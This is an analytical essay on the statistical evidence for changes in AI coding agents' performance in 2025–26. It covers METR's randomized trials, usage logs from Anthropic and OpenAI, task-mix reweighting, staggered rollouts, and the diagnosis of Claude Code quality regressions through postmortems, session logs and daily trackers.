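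Three findings together would confirm the account. Success rates on a fixed set of everyday tasks would rise gradually across the models of 2025. Logs would show individual users switching abruptly to delegation, earliest among those whose work is easiest to check. The users who switched would be those for whom the measured success rate had just passed the break-even point. If success rates on the fixed tasks jumped instead, a sudden improvement in the agents would be the better explanation.

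### How to collect reports that carry more weight

User reports are worth collecting carefully because they cover work that benchmarks leave out. Willison recommends saving tasks that current models fail and trying them on later ones, but this can make a new model look better than the old one when it isn't. If an agent can solve a task half of the time but fails on the first try, its user may save that task as a failure. An equally good new model will then solve it half of the time and look like an improvement. Users should rerun the old model alongside the new one, several times each, and also save tasks that the old model solved.

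Blind comparison reduces the effect of participants' expectations on their ratings. The testers give each participant the old or the new model at random, through an interface that hides its name, and reveal which model it was only after the participant has rated the result. Participants should also guess which model they had, because a distinctive style or speed can give it away. If the new model's true win rate is 60%, excluding ties, about 200 independent comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If it is 70%, about 50 are enough. Ratings from the same person tend to resemble each other, so a small panel needs more comparisons.

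Recalled impressions are much weaker evidence, even within a controlled trial. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports a survey, taken during an experiment at GitHub, in which users compared that week's code suggestions with those of earlier weeks. Of the 25 who answered, 22 saw no difference and three saw an improvement. The 95% confidence interval for the share who noticed an improvement runs from 2.5% to 31.2%, and the respondents had chosen to take part.

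Impressions can also differ from logs over longer periods. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 48.4% of surveyed developers thought AI tools had improved the quality of their code, and 9.7% thought the opposite. But two years of logs showed no significant trend in how often AI users debugged. Debugging is an imperfect measure of quality, since people may debug more when they attempt harder work, but the survey alone would have suggested a clearer improvement.

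Surveying the same panel each time keeps publicity from changing who responds, but the panelists' standards may still rise. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examines votes in which people compare answers from two models and can mark both as bad. If "both bad" votes become more common for the same pair of models, the voters may have become stricter or the questions harder, so the study controls for the prompts and for changes to the voting site. A panel can likewise rate an unchanged open-weight model in every round. If that model's ratings fall, the panel has become stricter, and the analyst can adjust the other ratings.

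The questions should cover the model separately from price, speed and usage limits. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) paraphrases Reddit complaints about Claude 4 that range from ignored instructions to outages and message caps. A single satisfaction score would combine all of these.

Finally, the panel has to be running before anyone announces a release. If members rate a few tasks every week without knowing when the model behind the interface will change, their earlier ratings provide the baseline that almost every report from the winter of 2025–26 lacked. The date when the ratings change would also help identify the cause. For example, such ratings could have shown whether Claude Code users noticed a change on November 24, when Opus 4.5 arrived, or on December 12, when it began to reason at length by default.

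## Real work: a repeated trial and records of delegated tasks

The programmers who described a turning point in late 2025 were judging agents on their own work, where they most need to know how well agents perform. Benchmarks only approximate that work, which includes vague requests, old code and colleagues who reject a solution that passes every test. But performance on real work is hard to compare over time. In a benchmark, every agent attempts the same tasks, whereas people who notice that an agent has improved start giving it different ones. A change in its success rate can then come from the agent, the tasks or both.

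### METR's trial of early 2025 and its repeat

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced open-source programmers and 246 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI tools for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI tools were allowed.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, describe a second trial, which METR began in August 2025. It covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the programmers had taken part in the first trial, and METR recruited the other 47 from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and newer. As before, programmers described each task before learning whether they could use AI on it, so they couldn't save the easy tasks for one condition. They then recorded how long the task took. METR (2026) gives these results:

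| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Repeat, 10 of the same programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Repeat, 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals from the repeat include zero, so neither result alone shows that AI saved time. But the difference between the trials matters more for identifying a step change. Tasks took 1.19 times as long with AI as without it for the 16 programmers in the first trial, and 0.82 times as long for the ten who returned. The second ratio is 31% lower. If the published ranges are 95% intervals and the trials are independent, this difference is about 2.3 standard errors, and one that large would occur by chance about one time in 40. But the ten who returned may already have done better with AI than the other six in the first trial. Comparing the ten with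 their own results from that trial would settle this.

The trials also can't show when the change happened. The repeat trial began before the model releases of November 2025, and METR gives one estimate per group for the whole period, so steady progress and a sudden jump in November would look the same.

### The missing programmers and tasks

METR considers the repeat unreliable, mainly because some programmers and tasks are missing from it. More programmers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably contributed, but it thinks that higher expectations of AI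 mattered more.

Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on 60 of a programmer's 100 tasks and 50% on the other 40. The average saving is 23%. If she keeps half of those 40 tasks out of a trial, the trial will measure a saving of only 16%. Now suppose a better agent raises the larger saving from 50% to 70%, and she responds by keeping out all 40. Her true average saving rises to 31%, but the measured saving falls to 5%. A trial can therefore miss a step change when the change is large enough that programmers keep out the tasks that would show it. METR expects this problem to get worse as agents improve.

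Some programmers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do by hand, and one finished none of them. This probably biases the result in the same direction, since people tend to give up on the slowest tasks.

Other problems, which METR judged less severe, could bias the estimate in either direction. Programmers often worked on something else while an agent ran, and found it hard to say how long the agent's task had taken them. They could make AI look too slow by counting the whole wait, or too fast by forgetting the time they spent checking. Some also wrote different amounts of tests and documentation in the two conditions, so the times didn't always cover the same work.

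METR concludes that its estimates probably understate the time AI saved, and that AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It bases the second conclusion on conversations with participants, and calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. The repeated trial is therefore better evidence that the early-2025 slowdown had ended for some programmers than it is of how much AI sped them up.

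METR listed several possible replacements for the design, including shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, which might persuade more people to take part. METR could also randomize people instead of tasks, so that each participant uses AI for everything or for nothing. This would reduce the incentive to hold back particular tasks, but more people would probably refuse to take part, and the trial would be less able to detect an effect of a given size.

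By November 2026, METR had piloted another option, in which everyone does the same task with AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model (trains it further for a particular purpose). METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

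This design directly measures the difference between two models when people use them. It also counts only human working time, so it matters less if participants do other things while the agent runs. But a single task can't represent a programmer's work, and making a program run faster is an unusually clear goal for an agent.

### How long Claude Code worked unattended

Companies that provide agents can study records of millions of real tasks without asking anyone to give up AI. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses such records to measure how long Claude Code's turns last. A turn begins when the agent starts work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn stayed close to 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early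 January 2026.

The rise was smooth across model releases. Anthropic argues that turn length should have jumped with each new model if capability alone determined it. The company suggests that users also came to trust the agent, gave it more ambitious tasks and benefited from improvements to the product.

The smooth rise is good evidence that people didn't change how they used Claude Code overnight, but it is weaker evidence against a jump in the models. Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, which spreads a one-day jump over a week. More importantly, users don't all switch models on release day, as the pull requests of December 2025 showed. If each user's longest turns doubled on the day they switched, but people switched on different days over three months, the combined figure would rise smoothly. Anthropic could check this by lining up the records by each user's first day with a new model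 instead of by calendar date.

Longer turns don't necessarily mean greater reliability, either. A faster model finishes the same work sooner, and an agent that gets stuck takes longer. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic thinks this may be because users returned from hobby projects to more narrowly defined work and because the number of users doubled by mid-February. If 0.1% of turns last more than 45 minutes, and new users then double the number of turns without adding any that long, the share drops to 0.05%. The 99.9th percentile therefore falls even if the existing users work exactly as before.

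Users' habits also varied with experience. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can let it approve everything automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for those with around ten sessions. Anthropic attributes this to beginners checking each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when it needs redirecting.

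An increase in interruptions therefore doesn't mean that an agent has become less reliable. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they had already received enough help to continue on their own in 7%.

Learning may not explain all of the differences between beginners and experienced users. The figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by early 2026 was an unusually heavy user. Such people may have approved more actions automatically from the start. Comparing their first 50 sessions with other users' first 50 would show how much of the difference predated their experience.

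Anthropic has a more direct measure for its own staff. Claude Code's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But Claude rated each session's complexity and success, so a change in how it rated either could affect the result.

### How quickly the work changes

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Over that period, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on writing and data analysis rose from about 10% to 20%. The decline in debugging could mean that the code had fewer bugs, or just that people had found other uses for the agent.

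Anthropic also estimated what the work in each session would cost on a freelance marketplace. The average estimate rose by 27%, but it rose more for building software (43%), operating it (34%) and fixing it (32%). Either the estimate rose less for other kinds of work or people shifted toward cheaper kinds, but the average alone doesn't show which.

### OpenAI's success rates on delegated tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often agents finish the research tasks that the company's staff delegate to them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the results for tasks of two lengths, where length is the estimated time a person would need.

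| Length of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are the shares of tasks that agents completed without human intervention. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report with the same main title, published on September 6, describes the method. An AI classifier examines records of staff sessions with agents and judges whether each task succeeded. OpenAI then groups the tasks by estimated human time and excludes those with an uncertain outcome. It updated the method for the November comparison, so some of these details may have changed.

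Excluding uncertain outcomes can greatly change the reported success rate. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 23 clearly succeed, 27 clearly fail and 50 leave no clear evidence. The reported success rate is 23 out of 50, or 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 23% to 73%. If agents then start running more tests, and these confirm ten successes that would otherwise have been uncertain, the reported rate rises to 33 out of 60, or 55%, even though no additional task has succeeded.

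The rate of unaided success also depends on how readily researchers step in. In the six months before the September report, they stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Some of those agents might have finished alone. If researchers waited longer before stepping in, the rate would increase even with the same agents.

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives stronger models and better choices of task as possible explanations. A shift from long tasks to short ones can't explain the rise, because success increased within both groups. But tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks that involved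 writing the code that runs finished models.

Suppose staff delegated only these two kinds of task. If monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of tasks, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47% even if the agents did not change. OpenAI's September report describes a notable increase in monitoring since January, although it measures this by the amount of text that agents produced, not by the number of tasks.

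Some of the improvement is probably real. OpenAI also found that researchers posted fewer requests in one of its main internal channels for technical help. Fewer people attended several teams' help sessions, and one team stopped holding them. These signs don't depend on a classifier's judgments, though people may ask an agent first even if its answers are sometimes wrong. A comparison of two months, like METR's trials, can't show whether the improvement was sudden.

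### How the total can fall while the agent improves

A change in which tasks people delegate can also hide an improvement. Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, in both March and September. In March, 80 of every 100 tasks are easy. By September people trust the agent with more hard work, and only 40 are easy. The overall success rate falls from 80% to 60%, even though the agent is as reliable as before on both kinds of task.

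| | Easy tasks completed | Hard tasks completed | Total success |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 72 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 80% |
| September, same agent | 36 of 40 | 24 of 60 | 60% |
| September, better agent | 38 of 40 | 30 of 60 | 68% |

Someone who saw only the totals would think the unchanged agent had become much less reliable. In the last row, an update has raised success to 95% on easy tasks and 50% on hard ones, but the total is still 12 points lower than in March. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

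### Reweighting to a fixed mix of tasks

An analyst can correct for the mix by measuring success separately for each kind of task and weighting the results by the same shares every month. With March's shares, the better agent in the example scores 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%, a gain of 6 points. With September's shares, the gain is 8 points, from 60% to 68%, because the update helped more with hard tasks. Both answers are correct, so the analyst should state which mix they used and preferably choose it before seeing the results.

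Reweighting can't correct for changes within a category. If people start to delegate harder tasks that still count as "hard," success in that category will fall. Finer categories reduce this problem. When Anthropic compared novices with experts, it matched sessions by kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and whether the user worked in software. An analyst could use the same records to compare months, matching sessions by everything else. The same version of the classifier should label every month's records, because a new version might rate difficulty differently.

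The weights could also come from a fixed list of tasks. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces an index of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 records and organized them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then assessed how much of each kind of work AI did. By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

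Using the same list and weights every month would prevent changes in delegation from affecting such an index. But the index measures who does the work, not how often the work succeeds. It could also jump even if agents improved gradually, because an agent counts as "leading" only once it does most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises.

### Following the same users

A change in who uses an agent can affect its success rate as much as a change in the tasks. In Anthropic's matched comparison, 15% of novices' sessions ended in success backed by solid evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 28% to 33% for users of at least intermediate skill. An influx of novices would therefore lower the overall success rate. Following a fixed group of users avoids this, but the analyst also needs to record who leaves, because people are more likely to stop using an agent that works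 badly for them.

The users who stay will also learn to use the agent better. Time since joining equals the current date minus the joining date, so an analyst can't fully separate gradual learning from gradual improvement in the agent or from gradual differences between earlier and later joiners. A sudden change is easier to identify, because learning is unlikely to make success jump in the same week for people who joined in spring, summer and autumn.

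### Replaying old tasks

Replaying old tasks removes the users' choices from the comparison. A company can save a random sample of delegated tasks with the original files and a way to check the results. It can then run the old and new agents several times on each task and compare their results task by task. A replay can't reproduce what a user would have said halfway through, so it works best for tasks that people hand over completely.

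The sample also becomes outdated as people delegate other work, and its solutions may end up in the training data of new models. The company could add a new random sample every few months while keeping the old ones. Running the same agent on the old and new samples would show how much of a difference in scores comes from the tasks.

### Staggered rollout

In a staggered rollout, a company gives an update to a randomly chosen group of users a few weeks before everyone else. Suppose success rises from 60% to 69% in the early group, and from 60% to 64% among users still waiting. The 4-point rise in the waiting group reflects changes that affected everyone, so the update accounts for the other 5 points. When the waiting group receives the update, its success rate should also rise by about 5 points, which provides a second test. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 5-point difference between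 the groups after the early release, at the 5% significance level, the company would need about 1,400 independent tasks in each group, or more if tasks from the same user tend to have similar outcomes.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used a related method on records from 718 firms that adopted coding assistants and agents at different times. Both technologies made coding more productive, but only part of the gain led to more software output. After firms adopted agents, code reviews took longer and a larger share of code updates needed revision. A success rate that counts a task as complete when the agent finishes would miss this extra work. Because firms chose when to adopt the tools, another change at the same time, such as a reorganization, could have affected the results. A company can avoid this problem by choosing at random who gets an update first.

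Random timing doesn't keep the tasks the same, however. If the early group finds the new agent better, its members may delegate harder work within days, and their success rate could fall. A company could address this by adapting METR's procedure, in which programmers had to describe each task before they knew whether they could use AI. The company would randomly assign each task to the old or the new agent only after a user had submitted it. Users would have less reason to hold tasks back than METR's programmers did, because at worst they would get the old agent rather than have to do the work by hand.

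## Claude Code's declines in 2025 and 2026: tracing a fall in quality to its cause

In August 2025, and again in March 2026, many users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Both times, Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to specific changes it had made and published the dates. Analysts can therefore test detection methods against known causes, which the other cases don't allow. However, outsiders can't verify Anthropic's accounts of the causes, and the company published few figures on how far quality fell.

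### Three serving faults in August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the 2025 decline to faults in the systems that deliver its models to users. The first began on August 5, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for inputs of up to a million tokens.

On August 25, a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips started giving high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear. Some people who wrote in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters, and some got code with obvious syntax errors.

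The third fault sometimes caused a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable next tokens to return completely wrong ones. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the flaw. Anthropic removed the workaround because it thought it had fixed the underlying problem.

| Fault | Models affected | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | August 5 | Fix began September 4, complete on Anthropic's own platforms by September 16 |
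| Improbable tokens | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | August 25 | August 28 for the Opus models, September 2 for Sonnet 4 |
| Wrong candidates for the next token | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | August 25 or 26 (Anthropic gives both) | September 4 for Haiku 3.5, September 12 for Opus 3 |

The routing fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, Anthropic changed how it spreads traffic across its servers, and the share rose to 16% in the worst hour of August 31. Complaints spiked on August 29, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with such a routine change. An outsider who compared the complaints with a list of model releases would have been even less likely to find the cause.

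Anthropic's first explanation was incomplete. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes an early notice that attributed 56.5 hours of lower quality in Opus 4.1 to an upgrade of the serving software. Willison found the notice notable because complaints about declining model quality often turn out to be unfounded. Anthropic added Opus 3 to the affected models in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), only on September 12.

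### Why the company's tests missed them

Before a release, Anthropic runs benchmarks and spot checks, then tries the change on a small group of users. It gives several reasons why these checks missed the declines. Its evaluations were noisy, and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a task can succeed despite a bad response. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

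The routing fault would have been hard to detect in any case because it affected a small share of requests. Suppose an agent normally completes 60% of its tasks, each task stays on one server, and every task sent to a wrong server fails. If 0.8% of tasks are affected, the completion rate falls by only about half a percentage point. If 16% are affected, it falls by almost 10 points, but Anthropic reported that share for a single hour.

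Users had very different experiences because the routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, later requests in the same conversation usually did too. Suppose 1% of requests get a bad response and each user sends 50. If each request is routed independently, about 40% of users get at least one bad response, and most of those get exactly one. If all of a user's requests go to the same server, 1% of users get 50 bad responses in a row and the rest get none. The average error rate is the same, but in the second case the few affected users report severe problems, and other users think they are exaggerating because they have seen no problems themselves.

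The fault's reach also depended on the platform. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. On Amazon's cloud platform, the fault never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's it affected less than 0.0004%. Two companies could therefore have tested the same model on different platforms in the same week and correctly reported opposite results.

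### Three product changes in March and April 2026

In 2026, the causes were in Claude Code's own software. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* found no fault in the API, the interface through which other programs call the models directly.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. This setting influences how long the model thinks. At the high setting, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much shorter delays. Anthropic explained the change in a message in Claude Code, and most users kept the new default. After further complaints, Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

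On March 26, Anthropic changed Claude Code to make it cheaper to resume a session after an hour without activity. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning as a record of why it made each change. The new version was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when the user returned, but a bug made it do so on every later turn as well, keeping only the latest block. The agent lost more of this record as it worked, so it repeated itself and made odd choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

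The deletions also stopped Claude Code from reusing stored input, which Anthropic thinks is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Complaints about forgetfulness and usage limits had looked unrelated.

On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction that limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final answers. It removed the instruction on April 20. These dates imply quite different experiences for different users:

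| User | March 4–25 | March 26–April 6 | April 7–9 | April 10–15 | April 16–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort, no long breaks | Less reasoning | Less reasoning | Normal | Normal | Word limits |
| Default effort, returns after an hour | Less reasoning | Less reasoning, forgets | Forgets | Normal | Word limits |
| High effort, no long breaks | Normal | Normal | Normal | Normal | Word limits |
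| High effort, returns after an hour | Normal | Forgets | Forgets | Normal | Word limits |
| Calls the API directly | Normal | Normal | Normal | Normal | Normal |

Public anger didn't follow these dates closely. Fortune (2026) described it on April 14 and Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) on April 16, after Anthropic had dealt with the first two problems. According to Axios, much of the speculation was that Anthropic had deliberately weakened Claude to save computing power or make more available for Mythos. Anthropic denied this.

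The deletion fault got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. A typical benchmark would also have missed the fault, because an agent taking a benchmark doesn't stop for an hour in the middle of a task.

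The word limits were also difficult to identify because Anthropic introduced them on the day it released Claude Opus 4.7, and anyone who upgraded then could easily have blamed the new model. Weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations using ablation, which means removing one line of the instructions at a time and rerunning the same model. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

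Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks or a margin of error. If the drop was three percentage points from a success rate of about 60%, testers would need to run roughly 4,200 independent tasks with each version of the instructions to have an 80% chance of detecting it, or fewer if they compared the two versions task by task. A drop on one evaluation out of many could also be due to chance, though the same result with two models makes that less likely.

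### What one user's session logs revealed

Before Anthropic published these findings, two programmers tried to diagnose the decline from outside the company. Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) credits Stella Laurenzo with filing the complaint on GitHub and Ben Vanik with the data analysis. Claude wrote the analysis, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), from Vanik's logs. It covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from January 30 to April 1.

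| Measure | January 30–February 12 | February 13–March 7 | March 8–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The analysis was right that the agent was reasoning less. Each block of reasoning in the logs has a signature, whose length tracked the length of the reasoning (a correlation of 0.97). Vanik used the signatures to estimate that the median block had shrunk from about 2,200 characters to 720 by late February. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, posting on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, named two changes that would have affected the amount of reasoning. Adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to reason, arrived with Opus 4.6 on February 9. The medium default followed on what he said was March 3.

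The report also linked the decline to redaction. Between March 5 and March 12, Claude Code stopped storing readable reasoning in these logs, and the report described the timing as a precise match for the fall in quality. Cherny replied that redaction only hid the text and did not affect the reasoning. The report's estimates support him, because most of the shortening came before redaction began. The median estimated length then rose slightly, from about 560 characters in early March to 600 once redaction was complete.

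The three changes in Anthropic's postmortem also can't explain most of the fall in reading, because the number of files read per edit had already dropped to 2.8 in the week of February 16, more than two weeks before the first of them. Adaptive thinking or Opus 4.6 might explain the earlier drop, since the "good" period includes days on both sides of that release. The work had also changed, as Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time in February and often more than five in March, across ten projects. Rerunning a fixed set of February's tasks in March would have separated these explanations.

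Some of the report's most striking numbers are weak evidence. For example, a script that detected the agent making excuses or stopping early fired 173 times after March 8 and never before. But Vanik wrote the script in response to such behavior, so it may not have existed earlier.

The report also counts 80 times as many requests to the model in March as in February. Its percentages imply about 16,000 tool calls between January 30 and February 12, but it lists only about 1,600 requests for January and February combined. That would be at least ten tool calls per request, compared with no more than two in March. The early request logs are probably incomplete, which would make the increase look much too large.

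A third claim was that Anthropic had begun to ration reasoning when its servers were busy. The evidence was that the median signature length varied more by hour of the day after redaction, when the longest hourly median was 8.8 times the shortest, than before, when it was 2.6 times. But the longest median came from an hour with only 13 blocks of reasoning. Without that hour and another with 50 blocks, the ratio after redaction is also 2.6.

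Adaptive thinking remains a possible cause. A user on the forum sent Cherny reports of five sessions. Cherny found that the user had set effort to high throughout, but that the agent had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts. He suspected adaptive thinking and suggested turning it off. The user did so and reported similarly poor results, while another user saw a large improvement. Anthropic's postmortem doesn't list adaptive thinking among the causes.

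### What a daily tracker can detect

MarginLab, an independent company, built a public tracker in response to the 2025 faults. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the tracker runs Claude Code daily on 50 tasks from the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. On April 6, 2026, while the medium default and the deletion fault were both active, StanAngeloff noted in *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates* that the tracker's status was "Nominal."

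A normal result on a single day was weak evidence that nothing had changed. With 50 tasks and a success rate of 60%, one day's standard error is about 7 points, so a day's result has to differ from the baseline by almost 14 points to be significant at the 5% level. If the true rate fell by 5 points, a day's result would differ by that much only about one time in nine.

Pooling results from several days lowers the threshold, but slowly. MarginLab's is 13.8 points for 50 results, 4.8 for a week's 350 and 2.3 for 1,400. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point fall from a well-established baseline, a tracker needs about 760 results, which takes 15 days at 50 a day. If it also has to estimate the baseline, it needs about a month of results both before and after the change. The word limits of April 2026 lasted four days, too short a time for such a tracker to detect a 5-point fall reliably.

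Pooling also requires the analyst to choose which days to combine. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, avoids this by adding up small shortfalls until they become too large to ignore. To watch for a 5-point fall from 60%, an analyst would:

1. Set a reference value halfway between the normal rate and the rate to be detected, here 57.5%.
2. Subtract each day's score from the reference value and add the result to the running sum.
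3. Reset the sum to zero whenever it becomes negative, so that earlier good days can't hide a later decline.
4. Raise an alarm when the sum passes a limit chosen in advance.

| Day | Score | 57.5 − score | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | −4.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 54% | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 50% | 7.5 | 11 |
| 4 | 60% | −2.5 | 8.5 |
| 5 | 52% | 5.5 | 14 |
| 6 | 56% | 1.5 | 15.5 |

None of these days would be significant alone. If nothing changes, a limit of 36 points produces an average of one false alarm a year, according to a standard approximation. An analyst who reacted to every significantly low day would get about nine. A true fall of 5 points triggers the alarm after about 14 days on average, and a fall of 10 points after five or six. The last day the sum was zero gives a rough estimate of when the decline began.

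These calculations assume that chance in each task is the only source of noise. If servers or network delays also make whole days better or worse, the limit has to be higher, and the analyst can set it from the variation in a stable period. Reusing the same 50 tasks allows a lower limit, as in any paired comparison.

Broken tasks make a tracker less sensitive. OpenAI's automated review flagged 200 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro as broken. If an agent always failed 14 of a tracker's 50 tasks because they were broken, a 7-point fall in its pass rate on the other 36 would lower its overall pass rate by only about 5 points. MarginLab selects its tasks, so a smaller share of them may be broken.

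Even a clear alarm wouldn't identify the cause, because the Claude Code release and the model can both change. qwesr123's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* quotes MarginLab's policy of always using the latest Claude Code release and the best current model. A second daily run with an older, fixed release would help narrow down the cause. If only the run with the latest release got worse, the release would be the likely cause. If both runs got worse, the cause would more likely be the model, the servers or the test.

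### Two false alarms

A bad comparison can produce a much larger apparent drop than any of these faults. In spring 2026, a widely shared post said that Opus 4.6's accuracy on the benchmark BridgeBench had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% and called this proof of reduced reasoning. As BeInCrypto reported, the computer scientist Paul Calcraft pointed out that the first test had used six tasks and the second 30. On the six tasks common to both, the score had gone from 87.6% to 85.4%. The comparison neither showed a decline nor, with only six shared tasks, ruled one out.

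A study of GPT-4 had caused a similar alarm in 2023. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, reported that the share of GPT-4's coding answers that ran directly had dropped from 52% in March to 10% in June. Much of the drop occurred because the June version put formatting marks around its code and the testers ran each answer unedited. The change would have broken any software that expected plain code, but the drop wasn't a measure of programming ability. Testers can check for this by extracting the code from old and new answers in the same way and grading both again.

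### Detecting a silent change behind an interface

Providers sometimes record a change where few people look. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic screened prompts to Claude Fable 5 for sensitive subjects. In Claude Code, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered the flagged prompts, and only a separate log entry showed the switch. If Opus 4.8 had answered 10% of the tasks in a test and succeeded 20 points less often on them, the score would have been 2 points too low. If Anthropic had then loosened the filter, Fable 5 would have seemed to improve. Testers should check the logs to see which model answered each prompt.

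When testers find nothing in the logs, they can send the same short prompts many times and compare the answers with an earlier sample. Suppose the model answers "yes" to an ambiguous question 60% of the time, and later 55% of the time. Detecting that difference takes about 1,500 answers from each period. The daily tracker would need two months to collect that many results, but one-word answers cost very little, and a tester could collect them in an afternoon. Testers should first try the comparison on a model they know hasn't changed.

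This approach would have had difficulty detecting the routing fault of 2025 at its initial rate. If the wrong servers changed the share of "yes" answers by 30 points, sending 16% of requests there would shift the total by 4.8 points, which is detectable. Sending the initial 0.8% there would shift it by only 0.24 points, and detecting that would take 400 times as many answers. But because routing was sticky, testers could have opened 400 separate conversations, sent 50 short requests in each, and looked for conversations with unusual results. There would have been a 96% chance that at least one conversation reached a wrong server.

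A difference in short answers shows that something has changed, but testers still need real tasks to find out whether the agent has become less reliable. Anthropic notes that its repair of the token-selection fault could slightly change which tokens the model considers. A sensitive test might therefore flag the repair as well as the fault.

Tests that sent prompts straight to the API would have missed all three changes of 2026, because they affected only Claude Code and related products. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous tests on the systems that serve its users. In 2026, it added measures for the product itself. More of its staff will use the same version of Claude Code as the public, and every change to the instructions will go through a broad set of tests on each model. Changes that might reduce quality will reach users gradually.

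Outsiders can test the product too, as long as their tests resemble the way people use it. A script could start the same task in two Claude Code sessions, leave one idle for more than an hour, then continue both with identical requests. Between March 26 and April 10, 2026, the paused session would have repeatedly lost its earlier reasoning, while the other would have retained it. By running many such pairs, testers could have measured how much that loss lowered the agent's success rate.
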